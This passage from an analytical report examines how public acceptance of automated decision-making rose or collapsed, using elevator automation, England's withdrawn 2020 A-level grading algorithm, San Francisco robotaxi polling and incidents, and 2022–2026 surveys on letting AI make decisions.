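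None of this requires a tipping point. An owner who dismissed an operator saved the wages whatever other owners did, like a player in the naming game who earns a private bonus for using the new name. Each conversion may still have made the next one easier, because someone who pressed the buttons at the office every day would probably have been less nervous about doing it at home. But nobody measured how strong this effect was, and the Bass model can produce a rapid spread without a tipping point. Chicago changed early and New York later, but both were moving toward elevators without operators, whereas a tipping point could have left one of them with its operators permanently.

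The change also lasted for reasons that had little to do with imitation. Once an owner had paid for the conversion, bringing operators back meant paying wages again and losing the savings meant to cover its cost. This resembles hysteresis, but it comes from money already spent and would hold even if passengers did not influence one another. Passengers also had few reasons to demand a reversal. Lerch claimed in 1953 that automatic elevators were as fast as manual ones and substantially safer, and passengers could confirm several times a day that the car stopped at the right floor. Someone whose loan application an algorithm has rejected gets no such confirmation, so acceptance of AI decisions may not be as lasting.

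### One occupation out of 271

The elevator is also an unusual case to reason from. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) examined what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, usually because demand fell, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Elevator operators were the only occupation whose disappearance Bessen could attribute largely to automation.

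In most other occupations, machines took over some of the tasks and people kept the rest. Cash machines, for example, took over much of bank tellers' cash handling, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers grew. Customers got used to the machine while a person remained available at the counter. An argument that people will come to accept AI without a human present, as they did with elevators, therefore relies on a case that was very rare in those sixty years. AI may automate whole occupations more often than earlier machines did, but the history of elevators is not evidence that it will.

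People also tell the elevator story because the technology succeeded. The early critics of a failed invention seldom become an amusing example of misplaced fear, and often little record survives of why people rejected it. Looking only at successes makes public resistance seem like a phase that always passes. It also makes a sudden collapse of acceptance seem less likely than it is, because it leaves out technologies that the public tried and then abandoned.

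Lerch's caution light was one of the elevator industry's forgotten inventions. It flashed the word "OUT" to warn people on the landing that passengers were about to leave the car. An office building in San Antonio installed the first one in early 1954. The building company's president expected it to improve service and promised to watch the results closely. Gray found no record of how the light performed or whether anyone installed another.

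## Exam grades set by an algorithm in England, August 2020

On 13 August 2020, about a quarter of a million pupils in England received A-level grades for exams they had not sat. Pupils normally take A levels at 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. An algorithm set most of the grades that summer. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, dropped the algorithm four days later.

The algorithm was a statistical formula, much simpler than the AI systems now in use. Using it still meant delegating decisions, because its output determined the grades and the grounds for appeal were narrow.

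### How the model worked

The government cancelled the exams on 18 March because of the pandemic and asked for results that followed a similar pattern to other years. Ofqual had teachers submit the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject and the pupil's place in a rank order. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), people are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. Every year some pupils have a bad day, so the predicted results were far higher overall than usual.

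| A-level grades in England | A* | A or above | B or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams in 2019 | 7.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% |
| Teachers' grades in 2020 | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% |
| The algorithm's grades in 2020 | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% |

For each subject in each school, the model predicted the share of pupils who would reach a given grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p).

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who reached that grade in recent years. The model also used national data to estimate how a class should do given its results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. That estimate is q for the class of 2020 and p for the school's earlier pupils, so a class with better GCSEs than its predecessors got a higher prediction. The factor r shrinks this correction when GCSE records are missing. The exam boards then assigned the predicted grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them, and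 finally adjusted the grade boundaries nationally.

In an invented example, a history class has 20 pupils at a school where none of the last 60 pupils got more than a B. One girl has flourished since her GCSEs, and her teachers rank her first and expect her to get an A. Her GCSE results put her in the third tenth from the top nationally, while her classmates and the school's earlier pupils are all in the fifth. In a table that Ofqual uses as an illustration, 23% of pupils in the third tenth get at least an A, compared with 6.7% in the fifth. Her GCSE results therefore raise the class's prediction by (23 − 6.7)/20, or about 0.8 percentage points. Because no earlier pupil got an A, the predicted share of A grades is also about 0.8%, which is less than a fifth of one pupil. She gets a B unless the final national adjustment raises her grade.

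Her grade would have been the same if her teachers had submitted an A*, because in a class of this size the model used only their ranking of the pupils. At a school where a fifth of pupils usually got an A, she would have got one by being ranked first.

She would also have kept her A in a class of four. Ofqual considered the statistics too weak for groups of fewer than five, so those pupils received their teachers' grades, and groups of five to 15 received a blend of teachers' grades and statistical ones. Because teachers had graded generously, this favoured subjects and schools with small classes. About 70% of schools offering German had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 9% for mathematics. The share of grades at A or above rose by 13.3 percentage points in German and 0.8 in mathematics. It rose by 4.7 points at independent schools but only 0.3 at sixth-form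 and further-education colleges, probably in large part because of class sizes.

### From Scotland's results to the withdrawal

Scotland had used a similar approach and published its results first, in early August. LSE British Politics and Policy (2020), a university blog, reported that the strength of feeling surprised many people, and warned that relying on a school's past performance risked "baking in historical disadvantage". On 11 August the Scottish government restored the grades that teachers had given their pupils.

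Ofqual told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020), dated 27 July, that it would publish the precise details of the model only on results day. Its 6 August guidance on appeals let a school appeal if, for example, it had expected a very different pattern of grades because of its pupils' abilities. HEPI, a higher-education think tank, called in its article *A-Levels 2020* (2020) for a broader right to appeal against any grade that seemed unfair. On the eve of results day, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) still defended the approach as the fairest available.

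The next morning, 39% of grades came out below the teachers' predictions, and about 2% above. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but 3.5% of all entries fell by two or more. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) found that 68% of pupils got at least one grade lower than their teachers had predicted, and about one in ten lost three or more grades in total. Where teachers had predicted an E, the lowest pass, 28% of the results were fails.

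The government at first defended the process. On 14 August, the Department for Education objected in *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020) to reports that 40% of pupils had their grades "downgraded", saying that teachers' suggestions were only ever meant to be one part of the process. Pupils protested in London and other cities. On 17 August, Ofqual announced that each pupil would receive the teachers' grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher. Taylor said in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* that the change would remove as much stress and uncertainty as possible. Williamson, the education secretary, had earlier said that using teachers' assessments "degrades every single exam result", according to Tes' *Two thirds teachers back U-turn*. In *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results* (2020), he conceded that the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could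 reasonably resolve.

### Why it collapsed so quickly

On the same morning, about 168,000 pupils received a grade below their teachers' prediction. Their schools already had the higher grades on record, so these pupils could point to a better result they had lost, which disappointed pupils can't do in an ordinary year. The algorithm's results were slightly higher overall than those of 2019, but few pupils would have found this comforting, because they compared their grades with their teachers' predictions.

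The people who gained from the adjustment were much harder to find. Ofqual wanted to stop pupils from benefiting or losing out according to how generously their school had graded them. A pupil with strict teachers could not know that the algorithm had protected her from competitors with inflated grades, so she had no reason to defend it.

The model worked on one subject in one school at a time, so it often lowered several classmates' grades at once. These students could compare results within hours and had little reason to hide their anger. Robotaxi incidents in San Francisco, which affected far fewer people at a time, did not end acceptance there.

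Ofqual could reverse its decision within days because schools had already submitted the replacement grades in June. Pupils received the higher of their two grades, so nobody's grade fell and no pupils had reason to protest against the switch. The harm was spread thinly across universities with too many qualified applicants and across pupils in other years, whose grades became harder to compare. According to JCQ (2021), which represents the exam boards, 38.5% of A-level grades were A or A* in 2020 after the switch, and 44.8% were in 2021, when teachers again set the grades.

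None of this depended on evidence that the algorithm was less accurate than the teachers. Noden and colleagues point out that nobody can know which grade a pupil would have achieved in an exam. In tests on 2019 data, Ofqual's model came within one grade of the true result for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects. That offers a pupil little reassurance, because a single grade can decide a university place.

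The evidence on unfairness to poorer pupils is mixed. Noden and colleagues found no sign that these pupils were more likely to lose three or more grades after adjusting for school and subject. But the model made its predictions school by school, so an analysis that adjusts for school can't show whether pupils were disadvantaged by where they studied.

### What people thought before and after

Many people distrusted the grading well before results day. In April, 72% of university applicants thought it less fair than in a normal year, according to the Sutton Trust's *A Level Results & University Access 2020* (2020). In May, 39% of school staff expected a fair deal for all pupils. On 8 August, Tes' *Just 26% teachers see A-level and GCSE grading as fair* (2020) reported that the share had fallen to 26% in a survey with nearly 6,000 responses.

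The day after the results, *A majority of UK voters think that teachers alone should set this* (Bush, 2020) reported a poll of 2,000 voters in which 52% wanted grades to depend solely on teachers' judgement, without moderation by Ofqual or anyone else, while 15% disagreed. Yet 45% thought schools would inflate their results, and 18% thought they wouldn't. When asked for their preferred solution, 37% chose teachers' grades, 29% chose exams once schools reopened, and 15% chose moderation based on a school's past results. After the withdrawal, 65.9% of the 1,225 people who answered a Twitter poll by Tes wanted Ofqual to drop the algorithm, but such polls attract people with strong views.

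These polls can't show how far acceptance fell when the A-level results came out on 13 August, because no group was asked the same question both before and after that date. The only decline they recorded, among school staff, came before the results.

Algorithm aversion may explain why respondents preferred teachers they expected to exaggerate, but the voters' poll doesn't establish this because its questions about moderation did not mention an algorithm. Respondents may instead have objected to judging pupils by earlier pupils' results, in which case a committee applying the same rule by hand would have been just as unpopular.

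### A tipping point or a withdrawn policy

The public seems never to have approved of the model much. People tolerated it, and that toleration ended within days, probably in part because many of them were reacting separately to the same event, as people do when they open umbrellas in the rain. Many pupils who lost a university place would have complained even if nobody else had, so their thresholds, in Granovetter's terms, were close to zero.

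Imitation may well have made the protests larger. A pupil who would have accepted one lost grade could have joined in when classmates objected, and Scotland's reversal had shown that complaints could work. But nobody measured how much more likely people became to object when others did, so opposition may have passed a tipping point or simply grown in proportion to the bad news.

The fall in the algorithm's use is even weaker evidence of a tipping point. Use fell from nearly every school to none because the regulator changed the rule for the whole country, which a government can do under pressure from a minority. If each school had been free to choose between the two sets of grades, most would probably have taken their teachers' grades immediately, because their pupils would have gained regardless of what other schools did. Like a large private bonus in the naming game, this would have produced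 a rapid change with no tipping point.

The case for interdependence is stronger for governments. Once Scotland had restored its teachers' grades, English pupils with lowered grades had to compete against Scottish pupils for some of the same university places. Each government that restored teachers' grades made it harder for the next to refuse. But Williamson gave a different reason in his statement, and with so few governments involved, it is hard to separate the influence of Scotland's example from domestic pressure.

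There is also little evidence on whether the public's rejection of the algorithm would have outlasted its cause. Grades rose further in 2021, which strengthened the case for some statistical check, but the government did not bring the algorithm back. The reason may have been hysteresis in public opinion, or ministers may have been unwilling to risk a second humiliation. Exams returned in 2022, so the government no longer had to choose how to award grades without them.

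### AI marking since 2020

It is difficult to establish whether the episode made people in Britain warier of algorithms in general. That would require surveys with the same questions before and after August 2020, and a way to separate the episode's effect from everything else that changed during the pandemic. Other public bodies had their own reasons to reconsider their use of algorithms. On 4 August, before any English pupil had seen a grade, the Home Office agreed to stop using an algorithm that sorted visa applications, following a legal challenge.

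Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from January 2026, states that using AI as the only means of deciding a pupil's mark breaks the regulator's rules. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* traces this to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person" who makes judgements. That definition would exclude AI even if the 2020 algorithm had never been used, so the ban alone is not evidence that the algorithm had a lasting effect.

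The arguments of Ofqual, the exams regulator, resemble the lessons of that summer. In an article for Tes, it wrote that any innovation must maintain trust in qualifications, and that pupils legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their work. Its chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs on 13 January 2026 that AI was not yet ready to mark GCSEs and A levels, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). Sky News (2026) reported from the same hearing that he thought pupils should be able to ask why they received a mark, and that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker.

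Some in the industry want to move faster. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a system that passes an answer to a human when the AI's confidence is low. The association represents businesses that could profit from such systems, but it makes a fair point that human examiners get tired and their standards drift.

Unlike the 2020 algorithm, an AI marker would assess each pupil's own answers. The girl in the history class could earn her A whatever earlier pupils at her school had done. But results would still reach everyone on the same day, so a systematic fault could again lower the grades of thousands of identifiable pupils at once. If humans had checked only the doubtful answers, there would be no second set of grades to fall back on. Examiners would have to mark the papers again while universities waited, so anger could build as fast as it did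 in 2020, and the government could not end it in four days.

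## Robotaxis in San Francisco, 2021 to 2026

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi. Its software decides when to brake for a cyclist and whether a gap in traffic is wide enough, and a wrong decision can kill someone inside or outside the car. In San Francisco, support for allowing these cars rose from less than half of voters in 2023 to two thirds in 2025, the clearest recent rise in acceptance of a machine making safety-critical decisions. Anyone who walks or drives in the city encounters the cars, so most of the people who have to accept them are not passengers.

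### Two companies, then one

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began giving rides to selected testers in San Francisco in 2021, at first with an employee at the wheel. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, offered the public driverless rides the next year. In August 2023, state regulators allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. Some opponents put traffic cones on the cars' bonnets to immobilise them.

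On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo kept operating, and in June 2024 it dropped its waiting list and let anyone in San Francisco order a ride.

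### What voters told GrowSF

The main evidence that opinion changed comes from GrowSF, a local political group sympathetic to robotaxis. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) compares two polls that asked whether voters supported "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads" and carry passengers. For the second poll, the polling firm FM3 interviewed 802 voters by telephone and online between 10 and 20 July 2025. The margin of error was 3.5 points.

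| Answer | September 2023 | July 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% | +19 |
| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% | +4 |
| Neither | 6% | 4% | −2 |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% | −3 |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% | −19 |

Total support rose from 44% to 67%, and opposition fell from 51% to 29%. These changes are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference would be about six points even if the first poll had reached only 400 people.

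GrowSF concludes that the cars won over their most vocal critics. Each poll used a different sample of people, so the results don't show who changed their mind, but the totals give the claim some support. Opposition fell by 22 points, and only 16% of voters were mildly opposed at first. If the electorate stayed much the same, at least six of those points must have come from people who had been strongly opposed.

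The first poll also came before the Cruise collision. GrowSF published *September 2023 Poll Results* (2023) on 18 October, 16 days after the collision, but voters had answered in September. The comparison therefore skips the months when support was probably lowest, and support may have risen by more than 23 points from that low.

### Failures since the July 2025 poll

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said that a surge in requests for remote assistance had slowed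 its response. It declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it had.

In April 2026, several Waymo cars drove past closures and into freeway construction zones. After more incidents in May, the company suspended its freeway service. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that it then recalled all 3,871 cars running the affected software. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in gridlock after the Fourth of July fireworks. In response, Mayor Daniel Lurie urged the state to set tougher standards before letting operators expand, according to Axios (2026). The recall lasted six weeks, and at the end of July Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days.

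The best independent evidence on safety, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), appeared in the same month. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, counted only crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles, 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same cities. In San Francisco the rate was only 35% lower. Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that the smaller gap may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

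The study can't have caused the rise in support, because it came out a year after GrowSF's second poll. It also doesn't settle the argument about the blackout, because its data end in 2024 and only cover crashes, which leaves out cars that block an ambulance without hitting anything.

*Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that California's Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California on 14 August. On 17 November, the state ordered the company off California's freeways after further encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

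In the only poll of the city from 2026, the *San Francisco Chronicle* surveyed 1,077 registered voters and found that 42% called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% took a negative view and 39% had mixed feelings. Among self-described progressives, 25% were positive and 30% negative, while among moderates, 54% were positive and 10% negative. In its article, republished by the trade magazine Mass Transit, the *Chronicle* mentioned the blackout but not the construction zones or the July gridlock.

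The *Chronicle*'s 42% doesn't establish that support had fallen from GrowSF's 67%, because the two polls asked different questions. GrowSF asked whether to allow the cars, while the *Chronicle* asked whether they were good and offered a middle answer. Of the *Chronicle*'s respondents, 39% had mixed feelings. If that group was made up of 25% who would allow the cars, 11% who would not, and 3% who were unsure, the results would match GrowSF's exactly. Support may have dipped after the blackout and recovered, or it may not have changed, and a single poll can't show which.

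### Cities with and without robotaxis

Most Americans still don't want robotaxis where they live. The polling company YouGov has asked three times whether people would support or oppose allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town, a question close to GrowSF's. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), a survey of 1,109 citizens in March 2025, found 25% in support and 56% opposed. That September, 24% were in support and 58% opposed. By early May 2026, support was 31% and opposition 51%, according to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026). In the same survey, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in, and 7% thought a driverless car was.

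San Francisco's 67% is more than twice the national figure. But support in the city was already 44% in September 2023, 13 points above the national level in 2026, so later events can explain only part of the gap. San Franciscans may have been more open to the cars from the start, or the first two years of testing may already have changed some minds.

Other national surveys show similar reluctance. In February 2026, 71% of the 5,119 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Batur and Pendyala, in *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. A quarter felt comfortable with the idea of riding alone in a driverless car, and 74% wanted to be able to take control if something went wrong, which a robotaxi passenger can't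 do. In a poll reported in November, Toronto residents were willing to let Waymo test its cars only with a human driver at the wheel (Wilson, 2026, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*).

National trust has not risen steadily. The motoring association AAA found that 15% of Americans would trust a self-driving car in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 13% in early 2025, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*. The share who told Gallup that driverless cars were the safest option fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in late 2025, even as the share expecting the cars to be common within about five years rose from 19% to 31%, the Miami Herald reports.

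Support for robotaxis is higher where they already operate. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports that, in a survey of more than 3,000 consumers, 52% of those living in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Some of that difference must come from the kinds of cities Waymo chose. Even if the cars caused all of it, their spread would explain little of the recent national rise in support. Between September 2025 and May 2026, the share of people who told YouGov that driverless taxis were available in their city rose from 12% to 19%. An 18-point gain in support among that additional 7% of the population would add only 1.3 points to the national figure, which rose by seven points.

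Los Angeles, where Waymo expanded in 2023, shows that the presence of robotaxis doesn't guarantee confidence in them. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* describes an early 2026 survey of 1,280 county residents, in which 5% had used a driverless taxi in the past year and 9% considered them safe from accidents. Confidence in other cars was also low, at 12% for Uber and Lyft and 27% for private cars. Los Angeles and San Francisco have the same state regulators and the same robotaxi company, so if acceptance had settled at very different levels in the two cities, this would be some evidence for a tipping point. But the existing surveys asked different questions, and much of Los Angeles County lies outside Waymo's service area.

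### Learning from the cars and learning from other people

A woman who crosses the road in front of a Waymo every morning may notice that it always stops and conclude that the cars are careful. She is learning from exposure, and would do so even if everybody she knew disapproved of the cars. Her neighbour may have no view on how the cars drive, but stop thinking of riding in them as reckless after hearing that most of his colleagues ride home in them. The response slope measures this influence of other people's adoption, not learning from exposure.

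In *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), GrowSF attributes the change in opinion to exposure, arguing that people are cautious about new technology but change their minds as they get used to it. Supporters in its July 2025 poll, answering in their own words, mostly gave reasons to do with the service: 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers, 18% that they were dependable or efficient, and 16% that they were safer than ride-hailing. Of the common answers, the closest to following other people was that the cars are "the way of the future", at 12%. These answers fit GrowSF's explanation, though people often don't notice how much others influence them.

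In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, against 5% of those who hadn't. But people who already felt comfortable were more likely to try one. For that to explain the whole gap, comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely as everyone else to have taken a ride. That is a large difference but not an absurd one for an optional service in a few cities. Batur and Pendyala found that people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education.

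The effects of exposure and of other people's adoption are also hard to separate because passengers' fares help pay for the cars. More passengers allow the company to run a larger fleet, so more people see the cars stop at crossings. By November 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. If each new passenger led, through extra cars, to more than one further passenger, adoption could sustain itself and have a tipping point even if nobody copied anyone else. The company and its regulators could still stop the process by limiting the fleet.

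People can also use the cars without thinking well of them. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while more of them considered using it. Someone may want a cheap ride home and still think worse of the company after watching a video of its cars in a construction zone.

### Five paths from 44% to 67%

Support rose 23 points in 22 months, which looks abrupt for public opinion, but two polls can't show how support moved between them. Each account below fits both poll results. The last column gives the support each one implies for August 2024, the midpoint.

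| Explanation | What happens between the polls | Support in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Support rises by about one point a month | 56% |
| Learning from exposure | Each month, 2.4% of the remaining non-supporters come round | 57% |
| Imitation without a tipping point | A non-supporter's monthly chance of coming round is 4.3% times the share who already support the cars | 56% |
| Change in the service | Support jumps soon after Cruise leaves, then stays level | 67% |
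| Late tipping point | Support stays level until early 2025, then rises quickly | 44% |

A poll at the midpoint with a 3.5-point margin of error could have ruled out some of these stories, but it could not have distinguished between the first three.

The service changed a great deal between the polls. In September 2023, voters asked about driverless vehicles had both Waymo and Cruise in mind, and Cruise was about to lose its permits. By July 2025, the question was almost entirely about Waymo, and anyone in the city could try it. Some voters may have thought all along that Waymo's cars were acceptable and Cruise's weren't, and changed their answer only because Cruise had gone, not because other voters had influenced them.

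The collision could have caused a wider collapse in public support, and the regulator may have helped prevent it. Suspending Cruise removed the cars that people had most reason to fear and let them separately judge its competitor, which stayed on the road. If both companies had kept running and Cruise had hurt someone else, opposition might have spread to all driverless cars. This cannot be tested, but support later rose, which shows that a serious failure by one company need not turn a city against the technology for good.

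### Data that could settle it

The simplest improvement would be to ask GrowSF's question every month, with extra polls after each serious incident. If acceptance has only one stable level, support should fall after an event like the blackout and then recover. If the event pushes support below a tipping point, it should keep falling after the news has faded and stay low even once the company has fixed the fault. The speed of any recovery would also be informative. Interviewing the same people each time would show whether strong opponents become supporters.

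Asking about each company separately would help distinguish opinions of the technology from opinions of a brand. This is possible again because Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has been competing with Waymo in San Francisco, where it was offering free rides in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). If a failure by one company lowered approval of both, acceptance would be more fragile than the aftermath of the Cruise collision suggests.

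To measure imitation, researchers would need to know when people in each neighbourhood first took a ride. They could then test whether people are more likely to take a first ride after their neighbours start riding, while allowing for waiting times, prices and the number of cars on the street. Such records exist, and YipitData (2026) used electronic receipts to compare 268 Waymo riders with 9,493 Uber riders who had never used Waymo. But the Waymo riders were unusually heavy users, and there were far too few of them across three metropolitan areas to compare neighbourhoods.

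Waymo's gradual expansion offers a better test of what raises support. People who live just outside a new service area hear the same news as those just inside it, and may have friends who ride, but they can't order a car from home. If support rose equally on both sides of the boundary, news or other people's adoption would be the likelier cause, while a rise only on the inside would point to direct experience.

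An experiment could measure the response slope directly, as Judek did with a stock-forecasting algorithm. Researchers could randomly split a sample of voters into two groups, tell one that 44% of San Franciscans supported the cars in a poll and the other that 67% did in a different poll, both of which are true, and then ask everyone for their own view. The slope would average more than 1 over this range only if support was more than 23 points higher in the group told 67%. About 600 people per group would be enough to estimate the slope to within roughly 0.25.

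## Surveys on letting AI decide, 2022 to 2026

Pollsters have asked people whether they would let AI diagnose an illness, teach a child, choose a job applicant or settle an insurance claim. Few respondents want AI to have the final say on a serious matter. It is harder to tell whether that reluctance is growing, because the questions pollsters have repeated for years are mostly about feelings toward AI in general.

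### From companion to doctor

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, who agreed or disagreed with four statements. Averaged across countries, 75.7% said they would use an AI companion and 60.6% said they would talk through a mental-health problem with a chatbot. Fewer would let AI teach their child (49.8%) or let an AI doctor diagnose them (45.3%).

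This ranking probably reflects the wording of the statements as well as the roles. The companion would "support me in day-to-day tasks" and the mental-health problem was "minor", so people could agree to both without delegating anything important. The statements about the teacher and the doctor come closer to delegation, although neither ruled out a human checking the AI's work. People answered in July and August 2023, when chatbots were much weaker than they are now.

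The best predictor of willingness was trust in online information. In the model, someone one standard deviation below the average in trust had a 30.4% chance of accepting an AI doctor, compared with 54.5% for someone one standard deviation above. (One sentence in the paper says higher scores mean less trust, but the scale's labels and all the results imply the opposite.) Optimism about the future made a difference of 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the role. Loneliness hardly mattered, even for the AI companion. Women were less willing than men to accept an AI doctor (34.8% compared with 49.3%), and this gap was the same at every level of trust. None of the predictors measured what respondents thought other people did, so the data can't be used to estimate a response slope.

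After adjusting for these predictors, Yankouskaya and colleagues still found differences of nearly 30 points between countries. Large differences between places with the same technology can be a sign of a tipping point, but countries should then cluster around a high level and a low one. For the AI doctor, national figures run from 25.6% to 71.3%. Two equal clusters near those extremes would give a standard deviation of about 23 points. The actual standard deviation is 12, so many countries must lie well inside the range. Differences in health services, laws and people's readiness to agree with survey statements could also explain some of the variation between countries.

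### The final say

People are much more reluctant when pollsters ask explicitly about AI acting alone. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults from June 2026. For each of eight tasks, people could choose AI alone, AI with a final human review, or no AI. When the task was translating for patients, 26% chose AI alone and 12% chose no AI. When it was deciding insurance claims, 5% chose AI alone and 46% chose no AI.

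Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* gives similar results for other decisions. In the survey, 5,154 adults answered questions about decisions on job applicants, loans, university places, parole and who gets a medical procedure first. For each of these, under 10% would leave the decision to unsupervised AI, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involved. More would let AI assist, with 34% accepting this for hiring and 26% for parole.

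In a survey of 1,099 American citizens in early April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 47% to provide accurate information. Only 10% thought AI was already better than professionals at complex ethical decisions, and only 13% thought it would be in ten years' time. The figures for judging court cases were the same. Most respondents are evidently not waiting for a better system they expect soon.

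Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 Americans which way of reaching a complex diagnosis they would trust most. Most (62.8%) chose a doctor working alone, 26.7% chose a doctor who then used AI as a second opinion, and only 7.8% chose an AI diagnosis that a doctor then reviewed. Because of the doctor's review, even that last option was not full delegation. Respondents could name only their first choice, and someone who prefers a doctor might still accept AI if the alternative were a three-month wait. The sample was also unrepresentative, since 65% were men.

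*85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) reports on a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 that asked people to imagine a medical AI that had proved more accurate than humans at reading scans. This premise removed one common reason for refusing AI, yet only 3% wanted the AI alone, while 81% wanted it together with a human and 14% wanted a human alone. Preferring a human alone fits the definition of algorithm aversion, but those who wanted both may have expected a human to catch some of the AI's remaining mistakes.

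Depending on the question, acceptance of medical AI therefore ranges from 3% to 45%:

| What people accepted or preferred | Place and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An AI doctor diagnosing them | 35 countries, 2023 | 45% |
| AI in their own diagnosis and treatment | US, June 2026 | 30% comfortable |
| An AI diagnosis that a doctor reviews, as the most trusted option | US, November 2025 | 8% |
| AI alone deciding insurance claims | US, June 2026 | 5% |
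| AI alone reading a scan, if it is more accurate than humans | US, March 2026 | 3% |

These surveys asked different questions in different countries, so the apparent collapse in acceptance since 2023 is not evidence of a trend. Showing a trend would require asking the same question repeatedly.

### A jump in 2023 and little since

The longest series comes from the United States. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the percentage of adults who feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life:

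| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has stayed within two points of the 2023 level since. The population could have passed a tipping point, or people could have been reacting to the same news, since the jump came in the first year after the release of ChatGPT. Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, which fits a common cause. Hysteresis can't be tested yet because the cause would have to go away, and chatbots are still in use.

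Although the national figure has been flat since 2023, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. In 2023, the youngest adults were 19 points less concerned than the oldest, but by 2026 the gap had narrowed to four points.

Yam and colleagues found the same pattern in medicine. In 2026, 37% of Americans thought using AI for tasks such as diagnosis would improve patients' health and 36% thought it would make their health worse, about the same as in 2022. But the share expecting worse health rose from 29% to 45% among adults under 30, while the share expecting better health rose eight points to 42% among people over 65.

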